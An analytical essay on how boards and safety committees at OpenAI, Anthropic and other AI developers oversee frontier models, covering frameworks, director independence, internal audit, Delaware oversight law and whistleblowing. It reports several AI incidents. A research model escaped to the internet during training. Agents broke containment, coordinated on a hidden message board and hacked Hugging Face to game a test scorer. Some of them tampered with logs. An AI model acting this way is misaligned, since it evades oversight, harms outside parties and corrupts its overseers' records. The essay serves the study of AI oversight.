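In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error during training, gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring model detected this, and the company paused training of its most powerful models. When training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet. The Insider attributes the pause to the company and names no individual or committee.

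Management also explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, the company did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Withholding a model from customers does not prevent incidents in internal tests.

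Managers stopped work themselves, which is encouraging, and they may have done so partly because they knew the committee could intervene. But the present evidence doesn't show that the SSC was responsible for these decisions. OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), doesn't help much. Under the process it describes, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. This could extend the committee's oversight well beyond release decisions, but "may" leaves open which decisions reach it.

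After OpenAI ended their employment, three researchers wrote to its directors and safety committees, asking them to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor. Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους* reports that the company denied dismissing them for their warnings and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle.

Their request concerned a choice that developers make during training. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its system card that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A committee that first sees such a model at release can reject it, but by then the company has paid for the training. OpenAI's directors have no published duty to answer a letter like this one, whereas the US Secretary of Energy must answer the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board publicly by a deadline.

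### How safety frameworks assign decisions

The Preparedness Framework assigns most of the work to management. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. Management may decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot block a decision by withholding it. The SSC can review the decision and require reports from management.

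The framework is stricter about training than this procedure suggests. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, but one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI had committed to stop developing any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified those safeguards.

OpenAI's framework did not provide a usable rule for lifting a pause. The company had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but had not done so when it gave Astra that rating. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI therefore improvised Astra's safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but its own managers had written them in the preceding weeks. The requirements may well have been good, but a board committee should have approved them before the restart, and OpenAI has not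 said that one did.

OpenAI now has a second framework. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, it described the document as a way to meet specific legal obligations in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework, it said, remained the foundation and included internal practices that went beyond the law. Not For Private Gain considers the new framework a weaker version of the old one, and lists these differences:

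| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Development of a model at the Critical level | Must stop | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | No such responsibility |
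| Internal use | Covered | Largely limited to models deployed externally |

OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework. Most of its commitments on training and internal use are in its other framework, where breaking them carries no such penalty. A company can reasonably keep its legal promises narrower than its ambitions, since a regulator could otherwise punish it for aiming high. But the enforceable framework omits the stop on developing Critical models, which is probably the most important commitment in either one.

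Anthropic had made a similar commitment in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

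This is a serious argument, and it applies to any company that promises to stop by itself. The drawback is a much vaguer trigger. An auditor can check whether a model passed a test and whether a safeguard exists, but a company's lead over its rivals is a matter of judgement, and managers who want to continue can easily decide that the lead is too small. Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining for its next model shows that it will sometimes slow down without such a promise, but its managers could also have chosen a shorter delay or none.

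The policy had already left decisions largely to management. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether training or deployment could go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This gave directors and trustees time to object, but the company did not need their consent.

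### Decision bodies at other developers

Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members at the time of the October 2026 filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, so they are less dependent on the founders than other directors might be. KSL's account of the filing mentions no power to stop a model. The committee is part of Anthropic's own board, unlike OpenAI's SSC, which belongs to a separate nonprofit that has a contract with OpenAI.

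Narasimhan and Liddell could still ask the full board to stop a training run or forbid internal use, because a board's general authority over a company covers both. They would need other directors' votes, and somebody would have to tell them about the run in time.

At Google DeepMind, the comparable bodies consist of senior staff. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold. Before the general release of a model with a listed dangerous capability, one of these bodies had to judge its safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that might greatly accelerate or automate AI research. The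 extension applies only after a model has acquired the capability, so it does not let the councils veto the start of a training run.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the company would stop developing a model and limit access to a small number of experts if the model reached the critical risk level and Meta could not reduce the risk. A leadership team would decide whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. xAI's framework of August 2025 proposed a named "risk owner" for each main danger, including cyber attack and loss of control. It also provided for temporarily shutting down a system if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. That provision could stop a model already in internal use, but it does not require anyone to approve the use beforehand.

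With a named risk owner, staff know whom to call in an emergency. But risk owners, leadership teams and councils of senior staff all work for the chief executive, who can overrule or replace them. Directors at Meta and xAI could do little to protect them, because Zuckerberg and Musk can replace the directors too.

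## Who sits on the board, and with what time and support

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is better placed to provide oversight than a council of senior staff, because its members do not work for the chief executive. Companies call such directors independent, but they may still misread test results, have no time to read them, or lose money if a model is delayed.

### Four kinds of independence

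A director with no financial stake gains nothing from an early release. Shares are the obvious stake, but a director may also run one of the company's customers or invest in its suppliers.

Independence from management is a separate matter, and means that a director does not work for the chief executive, owe their seat to the chief executive or hope for a job from them. Close friendship can also compromise a director's independence, though it is hard to write a rule about it.

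A technically competent director can judge whether the evidence supports what managers claim. For example, they would ask whether the testers gave a model the tools a real attacker would have, and whether the model could distinguish the test from real use.

Even then, the director needs enough time to ask such questions, and staff who can check the answers.

Suppose Osprey's safety committee has three members. A retired judge owns no shares and has never met the chief executive, but she needs managers to explain the test results to her. The company's former head of research understands the results but holds millions of dollars of its stock. A professor understands them and owns no stock, but teaches full time and gives the committee two days a month. All three might count as independent directors, but managers could still win their approval for a weak safety case.

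The SSC initially failed the simplest of these tests. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was meant to examine. He left the committee that September.

### One board in two rooms

By early September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had ten directors, all of whom also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair.

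Directors who sit on both the company's board and the foundation's board hear everything the company's board hears, so the foundation does not depend on managers to pass it on. But a director who has already approved a launch plan on the company's board is unlikely to find it reckless when the foundation's board reviews it.

The California Attorney General's agreement requires directors who sit on two boards to take annual training on their duties to each. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer provide the training. The officer's involvement is questionable, because directors need to learn when to overrule the company that employs the officer.

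Many of the directors also have business with OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain lists six of the ten:

| Director | Commercial tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
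| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Leads Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Leads the bank BNY, a customer |

These ties differ in strength. BNY could change its AI supplier without much harm to its profits, whereas Sierra's product is built on AI models. A customer may also want AI developers to be cautious, since a bank has good reason to fear a model that attacks computer systems. A list of ties also may not predict how a director will vote. D'Angelo was already running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

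Still, the ties matter because the California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the company's board decides which relationships would do so. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argued in October 2025 that four of the eight directors then on the company's board plausibly failed this test. By September 2026 the board had nine members, and only three of them (Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman) had no ties on the list of commercial ties. If every listed tie disqualified a director, only those three would be independent, two short of a majority. If only employment did, eight of the nine would be independent. The board should publish which directors it considers independent, and why.

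Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. The appointments suggest that the company had been looking for directors with financial experience. OpenAI announced them on 21 July, the same day it disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The appointments were not a response to the attack, because a search for directors takes months.

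### Part-time directors without known staff

Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and his research includes automated ways of testing how robust AI models are, as OpenAI noted when he joined. He is clearly competent, but he has another demanding job, and every member of the SSC serves part time.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A director who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. Directors need people who can do this reading for them and will tell them if the company's summary left something out.

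Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the foundation had any staff for overseeing the company. The foundation's first full-time employees had started only in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the hires it announced were for grant-making and general operations. It also had no chief executive. When lawyers in Musk's lawsuit asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He did not mention overseeing the company's research, which a nonprofit can do without a laboratory of its own.

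The foundation could easily get staff for the SSC. Under the California agreement, the company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could also pay for its own experts, since its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. That would be better than borrowing employees, who would have to criticise managers they expected to work for again. If the SSC has no staff, it is probably because the directors have not asked for any.

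### Did Christiano's appointment meet the requirement?

Both attorneys general wanted a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem.

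The foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, and Raj reported the same in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. An observer attends meetings but is not a director, so he counts towards the requirement. This was unclear at first because Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the foundation's and the company's boards, which would have left the requirement unmet.

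The two states worded the requirement differently. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, within a year of the restructuring the foundation needed at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who were not on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano satisfy this, about seven weeks before the 28 October deadline.

California's agreement requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director when the parties signed in October 2025, a newcomer does not qualify, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. If it means someone in office at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. The second reading will probably prevail. It matches Delaware's, and even the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company on its promises a year after the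 restructuring, accepts that his appointment met the requirement, though it calls the appointment the bare minimum.

The stricter reading would have separated the boards more. Adding Christiano left all nine overlapping directors in place on a board of 11. They may also have a majority on the SSC. When Altman left the committee in 2024, its remaining members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If all four still serve, Christiano is the fifth member, and three of the five are company directors.

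### A director who also advises the government

Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models. A footnote to the foundation's announcement commits him, in that role, to recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

The second half of that promise is more useful because a director of OpenAI could favour the company by judging a rival's model harshly. Staying out of every evaluation prevents this, but the government loses an experienced evaluator's help with the work he knows best.

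Some of the conflict remains. CAISI also works on standards, and a standard for all frontier developers would affect OpenAI but might not count as an "OpenAI-related matter". The footnote covers only his government work, so he can still vote at the foundation on how OpenAI should respond to CAISI. He may also know confidential information about other developers from past evaluations, which recusal does not address. The foundation did not explain who would settle doubtful cases.

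Christiano separated his roles more fully in an earlier conflict of this kind. He was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and he left it in April 2024 to join CAISI's predecessor. He has therefore helped oversee both companies, and has worked for one of them and for the government. This partly reflects how few people have the expertise.

### Anthropic's trustees and directors

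Anthropic's trustees are more financially independent than OpenAI's directors, because none may have a financial stake in the company. Their independence from its managers is less clear. Anthropic (2026) said in January that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company can influence who joins but apparently cannot veto anyone.

Trustees' terms last only a year, but in practice the trust has kept people for longer. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, who ran charities, joined at its founding in 2023 and left in January 2026. Their departure and the arrival of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left three trustees:

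- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, whose background is in global health;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who co-led the state's working group on frontier AI models.

In its registration statement, Anthropic described the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The January trustees covered the last three well. Cuéllar knew AI policy, but unlike Christiano, none of them had made a career of technical safety research. Having only three trustees also means that two can decide whether the third keeps the post.

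Time is also a problem here. When Cuéllar joined the trust, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and chaired the board of a large foundation, and he was due to lead two Stanford programmes that summer. Anthropic's announcement described his career in detail but did not mention how many hours he would give the trust or any staff to help him.

The trust has mostly chosen business leaders as Anthropic directors. In April 2026 its four were Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, who resigned from the board in May; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis. None came from AI safety research, so the person on the board who knows most about Anthropic's models is Dario Amodei, the chief executive. If the other directors doubt his account of a test, no director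 outside management can check it.

### Generalists or safety specialists

Anthropic made the case for experienced generalists when Narasimhan joined its board. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, in an industry where regulators may reject a product after years of work, so he is used to expensive delays. Experienced executives have also dismissed people, handled crises and listened to subordinates who were hiding something.

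OpenAI's 2023 board included the company's chief scientist and an AI policy researcher, but a veteran chair would probably have prepared Altman's dismissal better. The argument for experience is weaker in Narasimhan's case because he comes from the drug industry, where an outside regulator reviews the evidence and can refuse approval. Anthropic's board has to do much of that checking itself.

Specialists on a board can see dangers that managers have not pointed out. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argues that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. A director who thinks this way will ask whether a model's good behaviour in a test is evidence that it is safe. Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15%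 over three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

AI safety is a small field, and many of its specialists have worked for the companies they would oversee or have friends there. They may share the developers' assumptions, including the belief that a careful company should stay at the frontier. A lone specialist is also easy to outvote. A safety committee probably needs at least two specialists, alongside someone who has run a large organisation and knows how managers present bad news.

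### What banks' boards did before 2008

Nobody has measured which kind of board makes an AI developer safer, and there are too few developers to do so. Banks before the 2008 financial crisis are a reasonable substitute, because they also took risks that could hurt outsiders and that their directors struggled to understand.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored risk management at more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies on six features. Four were whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than was usual at other banks.

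Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. Their shares also fell less on the worst 5% of trading days, which was the study's measure of extreme risk. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower extreme risk in the next.

This does not prove that strong risk managers made the banks safer. A bank might appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans because it was already cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which accounts for fixed differences between banks, but a new chief executive could still have changed both the controls and the lending. The score also combines six features, so we can't use it to tell which matter most, such as whether meetings matter more than pay. Share prices measure losses to stockholders, who are not the people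 an AI developer is most likely to hurt.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and approved of them because shareholders were profiting. If so, directors use their expertise to pursue whatever goal they are on the board to serve, and an AI expert with a large shareholding could be worse than a director who knows nothing about AI.

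Formal independence did not protect stockholders either. *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) examined 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. It attributes this partly to independent boards raising more new capital, which protected lenders at stockholders' expense. This is mildly encouraging for an AI developer, since it suggests that independent directors will sometimes make a company safer for others even when its owners lose money.

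The evidence on directors' time comes from other industries. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, studied large American industrial companies and called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Independent but busy boards were no more likely to replace the chief executive for poor performance than boards dominated by insiders. The study counted only directorships, so its measure would miss most of the workload of someone like Vince, who runs a bank, or Narasimhan, who runs a drug company.

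## How news of danger reaches the board

Even a director with the time and knowledge to question a safety decision must first learn of it. By Helen Toner's account, OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that in July 2026 the company itself did not know its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whatever its powers, could not have halted an attack that nobody at the company had recognised.

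### From an alarm to the committee

News of danger usually starts with an engineer who notices something odd, or with monitoring software that sends an alert. On-call staff decide whether the alert matters. If they think it does, they tell a manager. The manager may tell the company's risk staff, who may tell an executive, who decides what goes into the committee's papers. Any of them may have a sensible reason for not passing the news on. If four people in a row each pass on nine out of ten serious warnings, only about two-thirds of the warnings reach the committee.

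Many companies use the "three lines" model, promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, to get news of danger to the board. The first line is the teams that do the work and manage its everyday risks. The second is specialists in risk, security and compliance, who set rules for those teams and challenge them but still answer to management. The third is internal audit, which checks both groups and reports to the board. The board should control the appointment and dismissal of the head of internal audit.

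At Osprey's developer, engineers would run the cyber test, and a safety team would decide whether the score had crossed a threshold. Internal auditors would check that the safety team had received every result, but would not repeat the test. If managers had held back a result, the auditors would tell the committee without asking those managers first.

Companies disagree about where to put risk specialists. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes how OpenAI moved biological and cyber risk work into the teams that build its systems. It makes the fair point that warnings can get filed and forgotten in a central risk team. But a specialist inside a product team may report to the manager whose schedule a warning would delay, so the company has more need of auditors who don't report to that manager.

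### An internal audit unit for a frontier developer

The fullest design for such a unit comes from Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They found that developers paid outsiders to test particular models and certify their information security, but saw little evidence that anyone checked company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Under their proposal, a chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. The audits could cover three levels:

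| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal what a model can really do, and whether its safeguards work | Quickly, as people find new ways around the safeguards | High |
| Systems | Access controls, monitoring, protection of the weights and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, what reaches the board and whether escalation works | Slowest | Low |

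Governance audits are the cheapest because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they can be falsely reassuring. In 2017 Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents. An auditor who read only the procedures would have found little wrong, but the company had left a known software flaw unpatched, and attackers used it.

Staffing internal audit involves a trade-off between independence and secrecy. Employees can examine sensitive material without it leaving the company's security systems, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also sell consultancy to the company, and managers will hesitate to show it model weights. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. A developer could start with a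 different arrangement and change it later. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024.

Auditors can learn what is supposed to happen from organisation charts and written procedures, but they need interviews and incident records to find out whether it does, and technical logs to check that the automated controls work. Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by giving auditors limited, monitored sessions in a secure room. If a developer still refuses technical access, its auditors should state openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

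How often to audit is harder to settle. Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year. Major AI models have been coming out roughly every 110 days, so a finding about one model could be three releases old by the next annual audit. Quarterly audits would keep findings more current but take safety staff away from their work. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks. Automated auditing can run continuously, but the software that does it also needs auditing.

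Gomez and colleagues recommend annual audits of governance, more frequent checks on fast-changing risks and automated checks where possible. This mix seems sensible, but they reason from other industries and have not tried it at an AI company. Stock exchange rules may not require AI companies to have internal audit. The New York Stock Exchange requires it of listed companies, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, proposed a similar rule in 2013 and withdrew it.

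### What Delaware expects directors to find out

Directors of a Delaware company can be personally liable if they make no attempt to learn about serious problems. This duty of oversight takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that the company has a reporting system that brings them the information they need. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach the duty if they:

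- utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls; or
- set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

In both cases the plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors who try to set up a good system and end up with a mediocre one are not liable.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A stockholder alleged that managers had received worrying test results for years, but that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that this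 was not enough to dismiss the case. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so directors had to try to monitor it themselves.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, a much larger company with a more complicated product. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that employees' safety concerns had no regular route to the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash the board accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and treated the crash mainly as a problem for Boeing's reputation. In September 2021 the court allowed claims against the directors to proceed on both grounds, the lack of a system and the ignored warning. A board can therefore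 discuss a warning and still ignore it, if it accepts the managers' explanation without looking into the cause.

Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing, not to the victims' families, because stockholders bring these suits on the company's behalf. The company also agreed to appoint a director with safety experience and create an ombudsperson for employees. There was no trial, so the stockholders never had to prove their allegations.

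Most such cases end earlier. Hackers compromised the software of SolarWinds, an American technology company, in an attack discovered in 2020. Stockholders sued, alleging that the board had gone 26 months without hearing a report on cybersecurity from the committee responsible for it. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 because poor reporting by an existing committee did not prove bad faith. Courts are also reluctant to blame directors for a lawful business risk that turned out badly. Hacking is generally illegal, but no court has settled whether a developer breaks the law when its model hacks someone against the developer's wishes.

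Evidence is another obstacle, because the plaintiff needs detailed facts before the lawsuit has properly begun. Stockholders can ask to inspect company records, but since 2025 Delaware has largely limited this right to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Minutes may show that directors never discussed a danger, but they seldom record conversations in which someone warned them about it.

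A frontier developer's control of its own models is very probably mission critical. Its directors should at least have a committee, a regular agenda item and a written rule on what managers must report. OpenAI has the committee, so a claim that its board had no oversight system would probably fail. A claim that directors ignored a warning would require proof that they had received it. The law therefore gives directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system, but a much weaker reason to check whether it misses anything.

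### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's staff and monitoring software noticed parts of the problem several times before the company understood it. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No companywide response; those leading the response to the 5 July incident did not know the message board existed |
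| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board and probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After a shared software service crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed known weaknesses; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
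| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Investigated, stopped the evaluations and connected its agents to the intrusion |

The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. They were trying to score well on a test of hacking skill that included impossible tasks, and most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

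The responders on 27 June identified the message board, but on 5 July the people leading the response to a more serious incident did not know about it. They treated the incident as a weakness to repair and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The agents regained internet access the day after evaluations resumed. Had the response leaders known that agents were sharing methods of escape, they might have asked whether the agents would try again.

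On-call staff could have mistaken the alert for a sign that the test was working, because OpenAI had asked its agents to attack software with some safeguards switched off. This is a reason to write the stopping rule in advance, so that a tired engineer does not have to decide during a shift how much unexpected hacking is acceptable.

The company also had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be generous, since the company had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors in its review. An alert would not have been enough unless someone acted on it, as the June decision shows.

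Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. One team did know, but nobody has shown that senior managers heard about it, so it is misleading to say that the company knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" the signs. Staff missed the significance of the first sighting, and they failed to act on 27 June, when they investigated the danger and let the evaluation continue.

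OpenAI accepts some of this criticism. In its technical report, it concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response"; in a shorter summary published the same day, it changes "could have" to "should have". It also admits in the summary that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. In neither document does OpenAI explain what the May team did with its discovery, who advised against stopping the run in June, or who approved the restart on 7 July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

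The independent investigation cannot fill this gap. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed were from 7 July or later. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The outside researchers therefore learned a great deal about why the agents behaved as they did, but did not examine why warnings about them were not passed up the organisation.

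Agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale. A committee could therefore receive a summary that accurately reports a falsified log. Internal auditors would need to check that monitoring records are stored where models cannot access them.

Internal audit would have been too slow to stop the attack once it was under way. A six-week review that began on 27 June would have ended on 8 August, almost four weeks after the agents had finished. An earlier audit might have found two of the main weaknesses before any agent exploited them, if the auditors had asked which evaluations the monitors covered and who could stop an evaluation at night.

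### When did the SSC know?

The earliest public sign of the committee's involvement came after the attack, on 24 July, when an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". According to the technical report, the investigation and repairs have been subject to the company's safety governance processes, which include the SSC. The report also describes teams reporting regularly to executive leadership during the response, but does not state when anyone first told the committee.

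In September Not For Private Gain still could not establish whether the SSC had heard about the earlier failures. It asked OpenAI to disclose how the company had kept the committee informed and what the committee did in response. The answers would change how we judge the directors, who had no chance to use their powers if nobody told them about the May sighting or the July compromise. If they were told, they allowed cyber evaluations to restart after agents had taken over an internal system.

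OpenAI has promised to set out more clearly when staff must raise an alarm, which teams must act on it, and who decides whether to halt or restart a run. These rules address the failures of June and July. But the outline in OpenAI's report does not specify how severe an incident must be before staff have to tell the SSC, so the committee may still depend on an executive's judgement.

### Going around the managers

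Employees need another way to report danger when their managers are the problem. A company can give staff a confidential line to internal audit or an independent director. It can also forbid retaliation, though employees who fear for their jobs may not believe the ban will protect them.

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher, said that OpenAI had given him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, a formal warning for writing to the board would discourage other employees from doing the same.

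In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

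California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against employees who responsibly report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person.

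For directors, the quarterly requirement is the most useful part, because managers cannot lawfully keep every such report from them. But an incident can begin and end between quarterly reports. The Hugging Face incident took about nine weeks from the agents' first message to the end of the attack. The protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an engineer who saw agents leaving each other notes in May would have struggled to argue that the notes posed such a risk.

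Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at OpenAI tried to silence the team that made the first sighting. Whistleblower protection helps people who understand a danger and fear the consequences of reporting it. That team may not have realised how much its discovery mattered, and a routine duty to report would have helped it more than legal protection.

### Can directors cope with more reports?

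More reporting could make oversight worse. Part-time directors may skim a thick set of papers and miss the one page that matters, and managers can later point out that the board received everything. Oversight law encourages heavy reporting because a long paper trail helps to show that a reporting system exists. Writing reports also takes up safety staff's time, and Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" when audits become too frequent.

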